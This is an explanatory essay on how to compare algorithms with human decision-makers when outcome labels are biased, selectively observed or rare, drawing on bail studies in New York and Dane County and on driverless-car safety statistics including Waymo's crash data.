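Police in Tennessee arrested a smaller share of Black offenders than of White offenders, and most of this gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but about half of the state's incidents with Black offenders took place in Memphis. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less, but they could not test either explanation. Some of the variation might also come from agencies that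 do not report incidents without an arrest.

At these rates, if the police learned of robberies by 100 White and 100 Black robbers, they would arrest 36 of the White robbers and 19 of the Black robbers. A tool that predicted arrest perfectly would flag nearly twice as many White robbers as Black ones, although all 200 had committed a robbery. For drug offences the error could easily go the other way, so assuming a constant bias against one group can't correct the arrest labels. Because so few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained on arrests will also severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

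Dressel and Farid's comparison of COMPAS with lay people also used rearrest as a stand-in for crime. Participants who received feedback were therefore learning to predict rearrest, which depends partly on what the police do. The published scores show who is better at predicting rearrest in Broward County, but not who is better at predicting crime. According to *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), all the tools it examined also calculate their scores from arrest history and demographic facts, so uneven policing can distort both the prediction and the outcome used to check it.

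### People as the answer key

In other fields the label is somebody's opinion. A radiologist marks a scan as cancerous, or a moderator marks a comment as abusive, and the algorithm learns to give the same answer.

Suppose three radiologists read 100 scans, their majority vote becomes the answer key, and the vote is right 90 times. A machine that reads all 100 scans correctly will score 90%, while one that matches the panel on every scan, including its 10 mistakes, will score 100%. The test can show that a machine agrees with the panel more often than a single radiologist does, which is useful if there is reason to trust three radiologists more than one. But no score can show that the machine is more accurate than the panel.

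To show that an algorithm is more accurate than a group of experts, researchers need a check that does not depend on those experts' opinions, such as a biopsy or a record of which patients fell ill later. Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO had such a check for the physicians who took part, because the answers were the published diagnoses. It could not have shown that the system was better than the doctors who wrote up the cases, since a correct diagnosis that contradicted theirs would have counted as an error. Even biopsy results depend partly on human judgment, because they exist only for patients whom someone thought worth testing.

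For some questions, a model's answers cannot be checked against the truth. If a model learns from jury verdicts, its developers can show that it predicts verdicts but not that it recognises guilt better than juries do, because every wrongful conviction in the data counts as a correct answer.

The wording of the question labellers are asked also matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues made up four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people on Mechanical Turk label every item in one of two ways. One group did not see the code and only noted which features were present. If a person noted any of the three prohibited features,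 the researchers recorded a violation. The other group read the code and said whether the item broke it.

People who only described the items produced more violations under all four codes than people who judged them, although the two methods should logically give the same result. On average, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and pets. Telling the describers the item's intended setting did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, can hurt somebody.

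The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the judgments. Training on descriptions instead of judgments led models to wrongly flag more items, and it reduced accuracy about as much as throwing away 50% to 95% of the training data. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Balagopalan says that reusing descriptive labels in this way leads to "harsher decisions".

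The codes were invented and the labellers were not officials, so the size of the effect might differ in a real agency. The experiment also can't show that the harsher models were wrong in any deeper sense, because it used human judgment as the correct answer. But it does show how someone could wrongly conclude that an algorithm outperforms humans. A developer could train and test a system on descriptions, report excellent accuracy, and conclude that officials miss many violations. Some of those officials may have noticed the same facts and decided that they did not amount to a violation.

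### Five sources of bias in the label

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between what decision-makers care about and what the data record, and they distinguish five sources of it.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target | A manager's review stands in for job performance |
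| Intervention effects | Earlier decisions changed the outcome | A pupil passed because the school provided a tutor |
| Selective labels | The outcome appears only after one of the possible decisions | A court learns about rearrest only for people it released |
| Selection bias | Earlier decisions depended on a person's characteristics, so the data over- or under-represent some groups | Judges seldom released people from one group |
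| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A caller told a social worker something that no form records |

Of the five problems, only measurement error affects tasks where the decision cannot change the answer, such as estimating the calories in a photographed meal. The other four arise only when the decision changes what happens next or determines what can be observed. Intervention effects are easy to overlook. For example, if tutoring helps the weakest pupils pass, the records will show that pupils like them tend to pass, and a model trained on those records may classify such pupils as not needing a tutor.

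Bail, medicine and child protection can involve all five sources at once, but experiments on people who work with algorithms mostly exclude these sources. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such experiments. Sixty-six were designed on the assumption that the proxy was the target, that the person and the algorithm had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None experimentally varied the effect of an intervention. In most of these experiments, a person who overrules the algorithm for a good reason that the label misses will appear to have made a mistake.

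The usual test on held-out data does not help, because it measures only how well a model predicts its label. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and others proposed in work on child protection. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be worrying about using it. In the earlier example, a perfect forecast of rearrest would not change the result for the 200 robbers.

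### Can better data or statistics rescue the comparison?

One remedy is to train a model on one recorded outcome and test it on others. If it does well on all of them, developers have some evidence that the first was a reasonable proxy. This works only if the errors in those outcomes have different causes. Rearrest, rearrest for violence and reconviction all depend on police action, so agreement among them shows little about crimes that the police never solved.

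Developers also need to check each group separately, at the score where the decision is made. The three hospital models looked similar on overall performance. The 3% of patients each model ranked highest accounted for between 10.5% and 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, depending on the label the model had learned. A developer who checked only such totals might well have approved the cost model, although the Black share of that top 3% nearly doubled from one label to another.

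Independently recorded outcomes, such as the blood tests in the hospital study, are stronger evidence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people speed in different neighbourhoods, and found that police issued tickets at different rates for the same amount of speeding. To tell whether a tool or a judge is more accurate, though, researchers need independent outcomes for the individual people both assessed. Surveys of crime victims can show that police records miss more crime in one city than in another, but they can't show which defendants committed the unrecorded crimes.

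When no such record exists, researchers can model the error. In the court example, the police would rearrest 120 of the people whom the tool flagged, all from the neighbourhood where they catch 80% of offenders, so the tool must have flagged 120 / 0.8 = 150 offenders. The judges' flags would lead to 68 rearrests in that neighbourhood and 17 in the one where the police catch 20%, so the judges must have flagged 68 / 0.8 + 17 / 0.2 = 170 offenders. The correction rightly ranks the judges above the tool because the two arrest rates are known. An analyst who assumed a rate of 40% instead of 20% in the lightly policed neighbourhood would estimate the judges' total at about 128 and wrongly rank the tool first.

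An analyst who does not know the rate can still calculate the value at which the result changes. With the other rate fixed at 80%, the judges are ahead as long as the police catch fewer than about 26% of offenders in the lightly policed neighbourhood. This calculation, called a sensitivity analysis, is useful when outside evidence puts the true rate clearly above or below that threshold. If plausible rates fall on both sides, the data cannot show who is better.

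More elaborate methods also depend on assumptions that researchers cannot fully check against the data. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) treats criminal behaviour as an unobserved quantity and arrests as a result of both behaviour and neighbourhood. Another method, latent class analysis, estimates the error rates of several proxies from how they disagree. It assumes that, among people with the same true condition, an error in one proxy does not make an error in another more likely. Two medical tests that work by different mechanisms may come close to meeting this assumption, but rearrest and reconviction do not, because an offender whom the police never catch is missing from both.

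For crime, the arrest rates are the hardest part to find. Fogliato and colleagues calculated theirs from incidents the police knew about, so the rates for all crimes, including unreported ones, are probably lower. They conclude that these police data alone are not enough to correct the bias in arrest labels.

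## Outcomes that are seen only for some cases

A court could not check all of its bail decisions even if the police caught every offender. It learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Someone held in jail can't miss a hearing, so nobody finds out whether jail was necessary. What this person would have done if released is a counterfactual outcome, one that would have followed from a decision the judge did not make. Such data have selective labels because they record outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision-maker treated in one way.

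*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes the same gap in other fields. A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it offers a loan and the applicant accepts the terms. A hospital may learn that a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor orders the test. People's choices determine which cases have known outcomes, so those cases are not a random sample. If judges have some skill at assessing risk, the defendants they jail are riskier than the ones they release, and an algorithm that looks accurate on released defendants may do worse on the rest.

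### A thousand defendants

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 70 fail to appear in court. An algorithm using the same files would also release 700. The judge releases 600 of the algorithm's 700, and 36 of those 600 fail to appear. The judge jails the other 100.

| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Would release | 600 | 36 |
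| Released | Would jail | 100 | 34 |
| Jailed | Would release | 100 | Unknown: 0 to 100 |
| Jailed | Would jail | 200 | Unknown, but the same for both |

The algorithm would therefore have between 36 and 136 failures among its 700 releases, a rate of 5.1% to 19.4%, compared with the judge's 10%. It would replace 100 defendants the judge released, 34 of whom failed to appear, with 100 the judge jailed, whose behaviour nobody saw. Its failure rate would be lower than the judge's only if fewer than 34 of those jailed defendants would have failed to appear.

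Statisticians call this partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers that the data allow when the data cannot fix a single one. A larger sample would not narrow the range, because it comes from missing outcomes and not from chance. With 100,000 defendants in the same proportions, it would still run from 5.1% to 19.4%. An analyst who left out the 100 defendants whose outcomes are unknown would report 36 failures among 600, or 6%, and wrongly treat the comparison as settled.

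Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues observe in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that machine-learning analyses often ignore this problem. The classic psychology studies that compared experts with formulas largely ignored it too. A study of hiring, for example, might look only at the people a firm had hired. This weakens part of the research tradition that Meehl began, but not the studies in which everyone's outcome was known.

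An algorithm that is harsher than people is easier to evaluate than one that is more lenient, because outcomes are missing only for the cases people refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the AI system was stricter than the loan officer, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had repaid. When the system wanted to lend and the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Similarly, a court that hopes to jail fewer people can't observe how the people it jailed would have behaved if released.

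### Borrowing outcomes from similar people

The simplest way to narrow the range is imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes using those of released people with similar records. Suppose released defendants with records like those of the 100 failed to appear 8% of the time. Then 8 of the 100 would have failed to appear, and the algorithm's rate would be 44 out of 700, or 6.3%, well below the judge's.

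Imputation assumes that the judge had no useful information beyond the file. But the judge released some people and jailed others with similar records, and may have had a reason. A judge sees how defendants behave and what they wear in the courtroom, and may hear something that no database contains. If that information is useful, the jailed defendants were riskier than the released ones who resemble them on file, and imputation makes the algorithm look better than it is.

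Imputation also requires cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases without them. If judges jail everyone with a certain kind of record, there are no similar released people, and a model can only extrapolate. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything relevant.

An analyst can assume a limit on how much the two groups differ in risk, rather than assuming they are equally risky. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy built a general method around such limits. In the example, suppose the jailed defendants' risk was at least as high as that of similar released people, but at most 10 percentage points higher. Then between 8 and 18 of the 100 would have failed, and the algorithm's rate would be between 6.3% and 7.7%. The result reverses only if the difference exceeds 26 points, which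 would make the jailed defendants more than four times as risky as released people with the same records. Readers can then consider whether a judge could plausibly detect a difference that large.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden differences would suggest that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They calculated how strong the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear, which they call the "breakdown" level. Their limits also changed which applicants counted as high risk, by enough to affect who would get credit.

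Lenders sometimes set the limit using a related outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another lender's loan. This outcome has the same weakness as other proxy labels, because a person may repay one debt and not another.

### Lenient and strict judges

Courts have another source of outcomes, because some judges release people whom others would jail. In New York, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, the choice of judge depends essentially on who is working in the courtroom that day. Comparing cases from the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, they found no link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics, which suggests that cases are assigned almost at random.

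Suppose a more lenient judge hears another 1,000 defendants from the same pool and releases 900, of whom 135 fail to appear. Contraction, a method from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), starts with these 900 and has the algorithm jail those it rates riskiest until 700 remain. The outcomes for all 900 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 85 of the 200 people the algorithm jails had failed to appear, 50 failures are left among the 700. The strict judge, who also released 700 out of 1,000, had 70 failures, so leaving chance aside, the algorithm did better.

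However, the algorithm did better when working on people whom the lenient judge had already screened. That judge jailed 100 defendants, perhaps because of something that only a person in the room could notice, and the algorithm's result benefited from those decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether lenient judges are unusually good at spotting the worst risks and report evidence that they are not. Contraction also cannot test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

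The same records can give a range for the algorithm's failure rate on its own. Suppose it would release 700 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, and the judge released 680 of those, with 45 failures. The other 20 outcomes are unknown, so the algorithm would have between 45 and 65 failures, a rate of 6.4% to 9.3%. Even the highest rate in that range is below the strict judge's 10%. Records from a judge who releases nearly everyone the algorithm would release can therefore show which has the lower failure rate, even when the strict judge's records can't.

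Both calculations rely on the judges seeing comparable defendants. Some studies must also assume monotonicity, which means that a strict judge jails everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus others. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely when the judges being compared are randomly assigned. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example from negligence cases. Each judge sees 600 negligent people and 400 careful people. One judge finds 59% of them liable, including 20 of the careful people. Another finds only 51% liable, including 180 of the careful people. The second judge is more lenient overall but much harsher on careful people, so a ranking by leniency is a poor guide to how two judges would treat the same person.

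Researchers have also used near-random assignment to study other questions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), for example, uses it to estimate how much racial discrimination there is in New York's bail decisions.

### 758,027 defendants in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used most of these techniques on data from 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, for whom a judge had to decide on release. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. In the study's New York results, "crime" normally means failure to appear, the only risk that state law required judges to consider at a bail hearing.

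The algorithm combined many small decision trees and used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The researchers trained it on one part of the data and tested it on another. They then simulated a policy that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, and imputed the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants whom judges had released.

The algorithm produced 24.7% less "crime" (here, missed court dates) when it released as many defendants as the judges did, and jailed 41.8% fewer people when it matched the judges' crime rate. (The paper's abstract and later published version give figures that differ by a fraction of a point.) Of every 1,000 defendants, judges jail about 264, and about 112 of those they release miss a court date. If the judges used the algorithm's ranking and jailed the same number, about 84 would miss one. They could instead jail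 about 154 people and have as many missed dates as before.

Some of the evidence against the judges requires no imputation. Of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm considered riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk. If judges had knowingly released risky defendants because they dislike jailing people, the stricter ones should have jailed the riskiest remaining defendants first. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and cut crime by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3% in order of predicted risk.

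The headline figures depend on imputation, which assumes that information only judges can see matters little. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this assumption in several ways. Their results were qualitatively similar under what they call fairly extreme assumptions about the unseen information. They also trained a second model to predict judges' decisions, and simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This model had none of the judges' private information, yet its release decisions were much better than theirs. If the private information were valuable, the judges should have done better than the model. The researchers conclude that whatever moves judges away from their usual pattern, perhaps a mood or a defendant's appearance, is mostly noise.

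These checks make it likely that the algorithm ranks flight risk better than New York's judges do on average. The size of the gain is less certain, since a smaller gain could still count as "qualitatively similar". Results were also similar in a national data set of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, with 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate. "Crime" there meant either failure to appear or rearrest. Even a standard logistic regression did better than the New York judges, although the machine-learning model's gain was 25% larger.

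New York's judges already received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, with questions such as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address, so the baseline did not reflect human judgment alone. Kleinberg and colleagues expected a court to use such an algorithm as an aid to judges rather than a replacement for them, and noted that judges might not follow it.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives a statistical test for whether a decision-maker's predictions are systematically wrong given the available information. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* (Courthouse News) quotes Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes about the risk of misconduct. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) think the task would be hard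 for anyone, because people generally struggle to reason about probabilities, even after experience on the bench. Because the 20% is a minimum, it doesn't show whether the other judges make such mistakes.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

A court that keeps the judge in charge needs to know what happens when the judge rejects the algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. The cases came from one American city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers developed methods for measuring how accurate the overrides were, even though the outcome is visible only for some defendants.

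*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than choosing cases at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The finding applies only to overrides, so a judge who makes a few poor ones but follows good advice in most cases may still decide well overall. It also suggests that banning overrides would prevent the best ones along with the worst. A more careful policy would measure the results of each judge's overrides and restrict only the judges who do badly, provided that past results predict future ones.

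### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In a Dane County trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in September 2025, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in randomly selected hearings, so the researchers did not have to rely on differences between judges. The trial still had selective labels, because the researchers could observe what arrestees did after release on a signature, but not what those asked for cash bail would have done if released on a signature instead.

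Because of the lottery, researchers can still calculate exactly how the recommendation changed the judge's errors, apart from chance. Suppose each arm of the trial contains 1,000 arrestees. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 700 on a signature, of whom 70 commit a crime and 630 do not. With it, the judge releases 680, of whom 60 commit a crime and 620 do not. Let *G* be the number of people in each arm who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. *G* is about the same in both arms because people were assigned to them by lottery. The judge needlessly demands cash from *G* − 630 people without the recommendation and from *G* − 620 with it. Nobody knows *G*, but the difference is 10 whatever its value. The recommendation therefore leads to 10 more needless demands for cash and 10 fewer releases of people who then commit a crime. If the two errors are equally bad, it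 makes no difference overall.

This works only if the recommendation affects the arrestee through the judge's decision alone. The assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told an arrestee about a bad score and scared them into coming back to court. One hearing must also not influence the next, so the researchers included only first arrests.

No such subtraction works for the score on its own, because no arrestee's fate depended on it alone. Whenever it recommended a signature and the judge demanded cash, the relevant outcome is missing. If *w* is the cost of a needless demand for cash relative to a missed offender, D'Amour shows that data from one arm leave a range of this width:

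(1 + *w*) × share of cases in which the judge was strict and the algorithm would have been lenient

Among the 1,000 defendants in the first example, that share is 10%. With *w* = 1, the range is 20 percentage points wide, from 68 fewer errors than the judge to 132 more. Each person whose outcome is unknown widens the range by two errors, because either the algorithm was wrong to release them or the judge was wrong to jail them.

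In Dane County the range was narrower than the number of disagreements would suggest. In the arm where the judge decided without the recommendation, the score's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in most disagreements, so the outcomes of those cases are on record. Only 89 outcomes are missing, about 9% of the hearings in that arm.

Combining both arms narrows the range further. Suppose the score would release 700 people in each arm. In the first arm, the judge released 600 of them, of whom 36 failed and 564 did not. In the second, the judge released 610, of whom 50 failed and 560 did not. Since the arms are alike, at least 50 of the 700 would fail and at least 564 would not, which leaves 86 outcomes uncertain. The first arm alone would leave 100 uncertain, and the second alone would leave 90. D'Amour notes that this gives tighter limits than the older practice of comparing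 an algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker.

The judge agreed with the score more often after seeing it, by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, but the judge's misclassification rate did not change, and none of the differences in errors was statistically significant. There was also no good evidence that the judge knew when to overrule the score. Following the score alone would have been harsh, especially on non-white arrestees, while the differences in missed offenders were generally not significant.

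How strongly this counts against the score depends on the outcome and on how bad each error is. The table shows how bad a needless demand for cash must be, relative to a missed offender, before the data favour the judge. The figure for any new crime comes from the published article, and the other two come from the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Outcome | How often it occurred | The judge is better if needless cash bail costs at least |
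|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 times as much |
| Any new crime | 25% | 1.78 times as much |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 times as much |

If both errors are equally bad, the trial shows that the score does worse than the judge on new violent crime, but it does not settle which makes more errors in total on the other two outcomes. The trial therefore does not support a general claim that the tool decides worse. But the data did not favour the score over the judge at any cost ratio between 0.01 and 100.

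The researchers also asked Llama3, an open-source language model, to decide the same cases. They gave it the facts that the score uses, described the risks on both sides and asked for a yes or no on cash bail, with an explanation. It too was harsher than the judge overall and in every subgroup. This is a fair test of asking a general-purpose model for a verdict, but newer models surpassed Llama3 long ago, and nobody had trained it on local bail outcomes.

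Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which the judge should follow the score, using a rule that follows it only where doing so would give better results even in the worst case. The rule selected a few arrestees with many risk factors, and the gain was only 0.4 percentage points. All of these results use interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

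### Why the bail studies differ

New York's judges did worse than an algorithm and Dane County's did not, partly because the two algorithms were very different. Kleinberg and colleagues trained the New York algorithm on several hundred thousand local cases. Dane County's, the Public Safety Assessment, applies a fixed formula to only ten facts.

The formula may explain much of the difference. Kleinberg and colleagues had their algorithm release as many people as the judges did, so it could outperform them only by choosing better whom to release. At equal release rates, the comparison doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error is, because every extra failure among the released means one more reliable person in jail. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A sensible ranking of arrestees can lead to poor decisions if the threshold is too strict,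 and a more lenient formula applied to the same scores might have produced better ones.

The studies also examined different decisions and outcomes. In New York, the choice was between release and jail, and someone who could not pay bail counted as jailed. In Dane County, it was between release on a signature and cash bail, and some people paid the cash and went home. The New York figures mainly cover missed court dates, whereas the published Dane County article concentrates on new crimes. Judges also vary, and if 10% of them can outperform an algorithm when they overrule it, as Angelova and colleagues found, a trial in one county may happen to include some of those judges.

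The trial is stronger evidence on the question it asked, because it did not have to assume anything about what judges notice. The New York study is better evidence of what a purpose-built model could achieve. A county considering such a model could combine the two approaches by having researchers train a model on earlier local cases and compare it with the judges, without letting it decide anything. The method used in Dane County makes this possible because it works for any rule that can be applied to the recorded facts, even one that was not part of the trial.

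### Ranking algorithms without knowing their accuracy

A court may also want to know whether a better algorithm than its current one is possible. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study this question for two groups of people, such as two races. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm using the same information can improve fairness or the accuracy for either group without making one of the other two worse. American employment law raises a similar question, since a hiring procedure that harms a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well.

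Missing outcomes make every algorithm's accuracy uncertain, but it can still be possible to tell which of two algorithms is more accurate. Suppose judges jailed 300 of 1,000 defendants, and a court's current algorithm and a proposed replacement would make the same decision about each of the 300. The algorithms differ only on defendants whom the judges released, where the replacement makes 15 fewer errors in each of two groups and jails the same share of each group as the current algorithm. Either algorithm's accuracy could vary by 30 percentage points, depending on how the 300 would have behaved if released. But both algorithms make the same number of errors on the 300 whatever we assume about them, so the replacement makes 30 fewer errors in total.

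Liu and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general test. They measure accuracy by counting wrong decisions, and they call an algorithm fairer if it gives each decision to more similar shares of the two groups. Measuring fairness this way doesn't require outcomes, because the decisions are known for everyone. The test checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the researchers can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the jailed defendants would have done if released.

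If the current algorithm would be on the frontier under some possible set of missing outcomes, the data cannot rule out that it is already among the best available. An analyst can then estimate the frontier by assuming, as in imputation, that jailed and released people with the same recorded facts are equally risky. The work is theoretical so far, and Liu and colleagues are preparing the software and the first applications to real data.

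## How much data rare fatal errors require

Even when every outcome is recorded, a comparison can fail because the error that matters most is too rare. About 15% of the defendants whom New York's judges released missed a court date, so a few thousand cases include hundreds of missed dates. American drivers kill about one person per 92 million miles, so a million miles without a death is almost no evidence of whether a driverless car kills less often than people do.

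### The rule of three

Suppose a machine makes *n* decisions without a fatal error. If its true error rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 decisions without a wrongful killing, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

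*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

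Even a fleet that killed half as often as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would still cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than people usually takes many more miles. The number depends on how much safer they are and on the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. The table gives the miles needed for a power of at least 80%, if researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring the cars safer when they are not.

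| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 50% | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 580 million |

The first two figures are Kalra and Paddock's. Their formula uses an approximation that suits counts above about 30, so the last two rows use exact probabilities. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using this approximation when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the approximation.

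They also treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, which, if anything, makes their distances too short. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022. At that rate, the first test would take about 224 million miles.

### Two per cent against one per cent

The same problem arises when researchers count decisions instead of miles. Suppose people wrongly kill in 2% of comparable decisions and a machine in 1%. For 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% level, the number of decisions needed on each side is

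*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Detecting a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10% would take about 200 decisions on each side, while detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500. In each case, the people would make between 40 and 50 errors and the machine about half as many. The number of errors largely determines how much a trial can show, so a claim about deaths needs far more data than a claim about overall accuracy.

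Nobody could ethically run the 2,300-decision trial with live weapons, because the expected result is about 69 wrongful killings. The formula also assumes errors are independent. Copies of a machine share the same software, so a single fault can cause many errors in similar situations, and the trial would then need more decisions.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis are the best-documented attempt to gather this much evidence. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

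Two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues, part of Waymo's own research, compare the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both. The first paper (2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

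Waymo has since applied the same methods to its newer data on a public web page, which has not itself been through peer review.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

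The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, which is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller numbers.

The expected crashes come from a human baseline, which Waymo calculated from police records in the counties where its cars operate. The baseline counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road the cars use, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense parts of a city. Waymo also raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this last correction, human drivers would have about 696 expected injury crashes instead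 of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

The rates being compared also have to use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing it with the rate of 1.9 would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

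Some differences remain. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so nobody inside can be injured. Empty trips probably explain only a small part of the result, because airbags deploy in empty cars too and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

### Which drivers, and which crashes

The average driver is a lenient standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, sober drivers have roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for all drivers, and a fleet would need about 470 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than sober drivers. Waymo says it uses the average because it wants to measure its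 effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for how far impaired drivers travel. But a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a comparison with sober drivers.

Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a closer baseline, human Uber drivers in San Francisco, and found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million miles from its driverless pilot there, too few to draw conclusions about serious crashes. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers still do not cover a wide enough range of outcomes for a comparison like its own.

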